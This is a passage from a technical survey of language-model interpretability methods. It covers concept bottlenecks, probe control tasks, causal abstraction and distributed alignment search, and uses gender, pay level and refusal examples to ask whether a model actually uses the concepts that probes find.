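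The outputs labelled as concepts therefore partly encode the class. This is a form of leakage, so the corrected accuracies are not evidence that the concepts alone are enough for the task. The uncorrected column is a better guide to how much accuracy is lost, at one to five percentage points. The concept names are not arbitrary, though, since human raters gave the corrected layer an average of 4.1 out of 5 for how well its concepts matched the texts that activated them.

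Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues add a second, unlabelled layer beside the concepts, but the model can then bypass the concepts by using that layer instead. To prevent this, they train the unlabelled layer so that a classifier can't recover the concepts from it. On DBpedia, this raised the rate at which setting a concept produced text on the intended topic from 21% to 76%. They also trained a chatbot with one coordinate for harmful queries, which detected them with 99.96% accuracy. Unlike the coordinates in the refusal study of Goyal and colleagues, this one has a clear name, but only because the researchers chose in advance to look for harmfulness.

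*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a much larger labelled layer, in a model called Steerling-8B. Its developers, Guide Labs, used an automatic annotator to label 1.2 trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. They placed the concept layer between the model's last hidden layer and the step that computes token scores. It splits the activation h into

h = k̂ + û + ε

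where k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, û is a similar sum for about three times as many unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. Because token scores are linear in h, each score splits exactly into the same three parts. An auditor could read how much a gender concept, if the library has one, contributes to the score of "yes".

This layer is in the model's own path, but it doesn't force information through the named concepts. The remainder, ε, is defined as whatever the two sums miss, so adding it back restores h completely. Guide Labs tried removing ε, but the model became noticeably less capable. They kept it and dropped it at random during training so that the model would rely more on the concepts. After a second phase of training, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. That figure includes unlabelled concepts,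 so the share an auditor can read by name is smaller.

The accuracy lost to the concept layer is hard to isolate in the finished model. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%, but those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, as well as different data and designs. Comparing smaller models trained with and without the layer is a cleaner test, and Guide Labs reports a small loss that does not grow with scale. The main practical limit is that the layer has to be part of the model's training, so an auditor can't use it to study a finished model such as Llama.

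### How many named concepts are too many?

Long lists of concepts make it easier to keep accuracy high, but they also make high accuracy weaker evidence that the concept names mean anything. With two classes, the class labels constrain only one weighted sum of the concept scores, and with 208 concepts, many different sets of weights can give nearly the same sum. The class labels therefore do little to determine which concepts the prediction depends on.

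Even meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions if there are enough of them. Suppose an activation contains only occupation level o and gender s, and a layer computes two arbitrary mixtures:

r₁ = 0.3o + 0.9s and r₂ = 0.8o − 0.5s

We could name r₁ "mentions the weather" and r₂ "uses long words", and a linear readout could still recover occupation level exactly, as (0.5r₁ + 0.9r₂)/0.87, and gender in a similar way. The same algebra applies to larger layers. If activations vary along 200 directions, a linear readout of 200 random mixtures of them can almost always match any linear classifier trained on the activations themselves. A layer with 208 or 476 concepts could be accurate for this reason alone.

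Limiting how many concepts the readout may use makes this harder. Sun and colleagues penalise the readout's weights so that most of them become zero. They also point to the *number of effective concepts*, a measure introduced with the image classifier VLG-CBM to control leakage and compare concept layers fairly. One simple way to calculate it is to average the number of concepts with a non-zero weight across classes. Like the penalty that Lachapelle and colleagues put on their readouts, a low count favours aligned coordinates as well as short explanations. Steerling-8B instead limits how many concepts can be active for each token, to at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled ones.

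A useful control is to replace the named concepts with random ones and compare accuracy under the same limit on concepts per class. The two sets may well score the same with hundreds of concepts per class, but with five, the gap would show how much the named concepts contribute. A bottleneck of width two has an advantage here, because two random mixtures of 4,096 activation entries would rarely predict the behaviour class well. If such a layer predicts accurately on held-out prompts, its learned coordinates must be related to the behaviour, whatever they mean.

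## Does the language model itself use the concepts the bottleneck finds?

A coordinate can be related to a behaviour without having any part in producing it. Suppose one coordinate of ẑ separates biographies of men from biographies of women. Three different claims could be true:

1. Gender is *decodable* from the activation, meaning that some function of g(x) gives the person's gender.
2. The bottleneck *represents* gender, meaning that the coordinate varies with gender and little else.
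3. The language model *uses* gender, meaning that its answer would change if the gender information inside it changed.

The scores on the biographies are evidence that gender is decodable and that the bottleneck represents it, but not that the language model uses it, because a rule assigned the behaviour classes.

### What the model's own behaviour adds

The refusal study is more informative because its labels came from the model's refusal probabilities. An encoder trained on these labels can succeed on new prompts only if its coordinates are associated with how likely Llama is to refuse, whereas a probe trained on human labels of harmfulness could succeed even if harmfulness had no effect on Llama's refusals.

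Something else may explain that association. Suppose Llama refuses a prompt only when it contains an alarming word such as "bomb", and always refuses when it does. Suppose also that such words appear in 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. An encoder could then predict the refusals perfectly from the words alone. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 90% of the prompts at the high end of the encoder's coordinate would be harmful, so a person looking at them could easily name the coordinate "harmfulness".

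The coordinate may also reflect the decision to refuse rather than a reason for it. A signal in the final layer that a refusal is coming may predict refusal better than any concept that led to it, and the prediction loss rewards the encoder for reading that signal. Telling these cases apart requires changing the model's activations and seeing whether its answers change. Goyal and colleagues did not do this and left steering to future work.

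### What a strong encoder can compute by itself

An encoder with up to 16 layers can do a lot of computation of its own. Llama's activation for an accountant's biography might record the occupation but not how well it pays. The encoder could learn from the labels that accountants and lecturers belong together, and output "medium" for both. The bottleneck would then represent pay level even though the language model never computed it.

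Research on probes has faced the same problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo. They then assigned each word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags, which is called a *control task*. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

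| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes did equally well on the real tags, but the large non-linear ones learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point and nearly quadrupled selectivity. The smallest hidden size that Goyal and colleagues tried for text was 64.

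Researchers could easily build a control task for the biographies by sorting the occupations into three groups at random instead of by salary, rebuilding the four classes and training the encoder again. If disentanglement stayed near the reported 0.86, the encoder could learn any grouping, and its success with pay levels would not be evidence that Llama has a concept of pay level.

Refusals need a different control, because an encoder might only detect which collection a prompt came from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that could be adapted. Its probes predict which states from a chain of thought succeed in a patching experiment, and success depends partly on a state's position in the chain. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that only position remains informative. All 50 probes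 at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For refusals, the researcher would shuffle the labels within each prompt collection.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model reached 74% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that an activation can't contain the information needed for a random task. An activation that identifies the word does contain that information. So if a probe fails the control, its accuracy is inconclusive, and Barez and colleagues describe low selectivity in similar terms. Passing the control would still not show whether the model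 uses the concept.

### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

*Causal abstraction* aims to test directly whether a network uses a concept. It compares the network with a simple algorithm, such as the income table, by making the same change in both. An *alignment map* rewrites the network's activation in new coordinates, and one or more of these represent a variable in the algorithm. The researcher copies those coordinates from one input's activation into another's, converts the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

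Unfortunately, a flexible enough map can pass this test on its own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some invertible map aligns any network with any algorithm under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
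4. The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that each activation identifies its input, so a flexible map can compute the algorithm's variable from the activation. The third assumption means that the inverse map can send every edited state to an activation that yields the algorithm's answer, so the map performs the computation that the test attributes to the network.

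The experiments went further than the theorem, because they succeeded on networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence describes one person giving something to another, and the language model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's variable records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters. On a different task, the most complex map exceeded 80% on a small network with random weights.

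*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that takes four bits and reports whether two comparisons give the same result, one checking whether the first two bits match and the other whether the last two match. The circuit might store the first comparison's result and the final answer without ever comparing the second pair separately. Checking whether those two stored values agree gives the second comparison's result, so an invertible recoding can make the circuit look as if it compared both pairs. An encoder that reads a final layer could similarly reconstruct one concept from another concept and the decision.

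The theorem doesn't apply directly to the bottleneck, because the bottleneck's encoder isn't invertible and its training involves no swaps. But if a flexible map can pass a test that intervenes on the network, accurate prediction through a flexible encoder is even weaker evidence that the language model uses the concepts the bottleneck finds.

Testing on unseen cases offers some protection against memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested a map on separate sets of names, its accuracy on the new names was low. The equivalent test for the biographies would leave whole occupations out of training. An encoder that had memorised a list of well-paid jobs would have no basis for placing an unseen one correctly.

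### What a linear encoder would cost

People usually respond by restricting the map. Sutter and colleagues note that their result does not apply to linear maps, and in the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy and the model's own ability rose roughly together during training. A linear or very shallow encoder would likewise make the bottleneck less able to produce concepts the language model doesn't use.

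However, such an encoder misses concepts stored non-linearly. Suppose two activation entries are each +1 or −1, and the concept is whether they have the same sign. A model could use this concept, but no weighted sum of the two entries represents it. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear encodings, and offer no principled rule for trading a map's accuracy against its complexity.

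Even a linear encoder can construct a concept that the language model doesn't use. If each occupation has its own direction in a 4,096-entry activation, a weighted sum can add up the directions of any chosen group. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still learned 71% of the random tags. A practical compromise is to report scores for linear, shallow and deep encoders side by side. If the linear encoder scores nearly as well as the deep one, there is little reason to accept the extra computation.

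### Why changing ẑ doesn't change the model

If a concept layer sits in the model's own path, a researcher can edit a concept and see how the output changes. The bottleneck is a side branch, so the researcher has to translate an edit to ẑ into an edit to g(x), and many different edits to g(x) produce the same change in ẑ. For example, a linear encoder that maps 4,096 entries to two ignores 4,094 independent directions. Moving g(x) along any of them leaves ẑ unchanged but may change the model's answer.

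For a linear encoder ẑ = T g(x) + b, the smallest edit that produces a desired change Δẑ is

Δg = Tᵀ(TTᵀ)⁻¹ Δẑ

The smallest edit isn't necessarily the right one. Take an activation with two entries, both equal to 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Suppose the encoder reads g₁ and the model refuses whenever g₂ is positive. Starting from a harmful prompt at (1, 1), we want ẑ to fall from 1 to −1:

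| Edited activation | New ẑ | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), the smallest edit | −1 | refuses |
| (−1, −1), the typical harmless prompt | −1 | answers |

One researcher would conclude that the model ignores harmfulness and another that it relies on it, although both made the same change to ẑ.

Searching for any code that gives the desired readout can fail badly at controlling the output, even when the code feeds into the model. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) studies text generators that use a concept code in their computation. To request a review with a given sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense, one method adjusts the code until classifiers attached to it predict those attributes. The classifiers did predict them, but across four models an external evaluator found the requested attributes in the text only 41% to 47% of the time, when chance was about 42.5%.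 Much of the output was repetitive or off-topic.

The codes had moved outside the region the generator was trained on. Their distance from the centre of the training codes was 3.3–3.7 on a standardised scale, compared with about 1.0 for codes of real reviews. Penalising that distance raised accuracy to 53–57% on two models. Accuracy was higher, at 68% and 82%, when a small network estimated the average code of real reviews with the requested attributes and that estimate was used instead.

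Inverting τ would probably be harder, because the language model was not trained to process activations chosen through ẑ. Taking an edit from real activations is safer than searching for one through the encoder.

### Swapping part of an activation

*Distributed alignment search* borrows its edits from real activations. It splits an activation into a concept part and an untouched remainder. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the concept's subspace, then

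g = Uz + r, where z = Uᵀg

To put one prompt's concept value into another prompt, the researcher combines the source's concept part with the base prompt's remainder:

ĝ = U z_source + r_base

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show that the choice of subspace is essential. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the sum of the two hidden entries, h₁ + h₂, exceeds 1.8. Copying the first input's value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". Copying h₁ instead gives a sum of only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, copying the first coordinate and rotating forward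 again gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer changes to "true".

In a large network, gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that swaps give the expected answers. The original search needed the subspace's size in advance, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size through a mask. Both versions require the researcher to supply an algorithm that predicts the answers, and Goyal and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need that knowledge. Researchers could therefore use the bottleneck to find candidate concepts, then test them on new prompts with alignment search.

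If τ is non-linear, the subspace U has to be found another way. *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes estimating it from pairs of texts that differ mainly in one concept. The main directions of the differences between their activations become the columns of U. The researcher then checks whether the subspace is stable when half the pairs are left out, whether it follows the intended concept, and whether it also tracks text length or sentiment. If the checks fail, the researcher should conclude that the model has no clean subspace for that concept. An auditor could apply this to a pair of biographies that differ only in "he" and "she".

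### Successful swaps can still mislead

Even a perfect swap result doesn't prove that the swapped variable is the concept it appears to be. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on swaps in a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. The swapped variable appeared to be the relation between the two differing words, such as that every dog is a mammal. But it could be split into the identities of the two words, so the model was storing those identities rather than the relation. Pay level could similarly turn out to be a list of occupations.

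A more serious problem has come up since, and it affects linear maps too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model with an entry a that records the gender of a sentence's subject but feeds into nothing. Another direction, b, sets the verb: "are" if positive and "is" if negative. Let a be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and let b be −1 for both, since both are singular. Now swap the combined coordinate (a + b)/√2 from "woman" into "man", leaving (a − b)/√2 alone:

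(a, b) = (−3, −1) becomes (0, 2)

The swap uses the idle gender entry to change the entry that controls the verb, so the verb changes from "is" to "are" as if gender controlled it. The researchers found features of this kind in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The example also suggests checking what happens when a alone is set to zero. The verb stays the same, which shows that the gender entry is idle.

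Swaps can also produce activations that the model never produces itself. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common techniques, including alignment search, produce such activations. This does not undermine a claim about behaviour if the difference does not affect what later layers compute, but it can mislead if the activations switch on pathways that are normally inactive. An extra loss term kept the edited activations closer to natural ones in a seven-billion-parameter model without lowering swap accuracy.

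Bao (2026), in *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering*, tested a steering variant that replaces the hand-written answers with the model's own output probabilities. The test used multiple-choice questions with Gemma2-2B. The table gives swap accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last row gives the accuracy from swapping the whole activation.

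| Method | MCQA dataset: answer letter | MCQA dataset: answer position | ARC dataset: answer letter | ARC dataset: answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering variant | 89 (95) | 63 (77) | 93 (97) | 42 (61) |
| Original alignment search | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 88 (94) | 76 (88) |
| Whole activation | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 63 (100) | 43 (74) |

The variant works well for the answer letter but poorly for the position, an intermediate step in choosing the letter. Suppose the source prompt has options E to H with the second correct, and the base prompt has options A to D. Swapping the position should produce B, but B isn't an option in the source prompt, so the model's probabilities on that prompt provide almost no training signal for it. Bao concludes that the method suits variables tied directly to the output.

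The decision to refuse is such a variable, while harmfulness and topic are intermediate steps toward it. A successful test with the steering variant would therefore give more evidence about a refusal coordinate than about the two concepts Goyal and colleagues named.

### Is the final layer the right place to look?

The linear step from the final layer to the token scores, which motivates the log-linear assumption, also makes the final layer a poor place to test use. An edit Δg to the normalised activation changes the log-odds of "yes" against "no" by

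(u_yes − u_no) · Δg

The effect can be calculated from the token weights without running the model, and it is the same for every biography that receives the same edit. As with the readout, a gender effect confined to accountants could then appear only because doctors are already near the ceiling. If the model combines gender with occupation, it does so in earlier layers.

Refusals are harder still. Later positions draw on earlier layers, not the final one, so editing the final layer at the end of the prompt affects only the first token of the reply. That token can be "I" whether or not the model refuses.

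Concepts the model uses in earlier layers may also be harder to find in its final layer. Sutter and colleagues (2025) experimented with a three-layer network that compared two pairs of inputs and then compared the results. Swaps through linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while swaps through non-linear maps worked at every layer. The third layer still contained the information, but in a form that took more computation to manipulate. The position results for original alignment search also vary by layer, with a best score of 93 and an average of 77.

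Decoding accuracy is a weak guide to the right layer. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe decoded parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A researcher should choose the layer by the effect of swaps and could then move the bottleneck there, since the encoder can read any layer and the log-linear assumption concerns the concepts and the behaviour.

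### What would count as confirmation

A good test predicts where a swap should have no effect as well as where it should have one. If the language model uses occupation level and gender as the income table describes, swaps at an earlier layer should give these results:

| Base biography | Concept swapped in | Expected change in p(yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Female accountant | Gender of a male lecturer | rises to the level for male accountants |
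| Female accountant | Occupation level of a male lecturer | none |
| Female accountant | Occupation level of a female doctor | rises to the level for doctors |
| Female doctor | Gender of a male lecturer | none |

The size of each change also matters. Suppose rewriting an accountant's biography from "she" to "he" raises p(yes) from 40% to 60%. If a swap raises it to 58%, and swapping a random subspace of the same size barely changes it, that would be strong evidence that the subspace carries most of the gender effect. If the swap raises it only to 42%, that would suggest that most of the effect comes from outside the subspace, even if the bottleneck predicts gender perfectly.

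The result should hold for occupations and phrasings that weren't used to find the subspace, and the edited activations should stay within the normal range. Removing the natural variation along the subspace should also weaken the gender effect, which would be evidence against a parasite feature. A failed swap is less conclusive, because the model may use the concept at another layer or token position.
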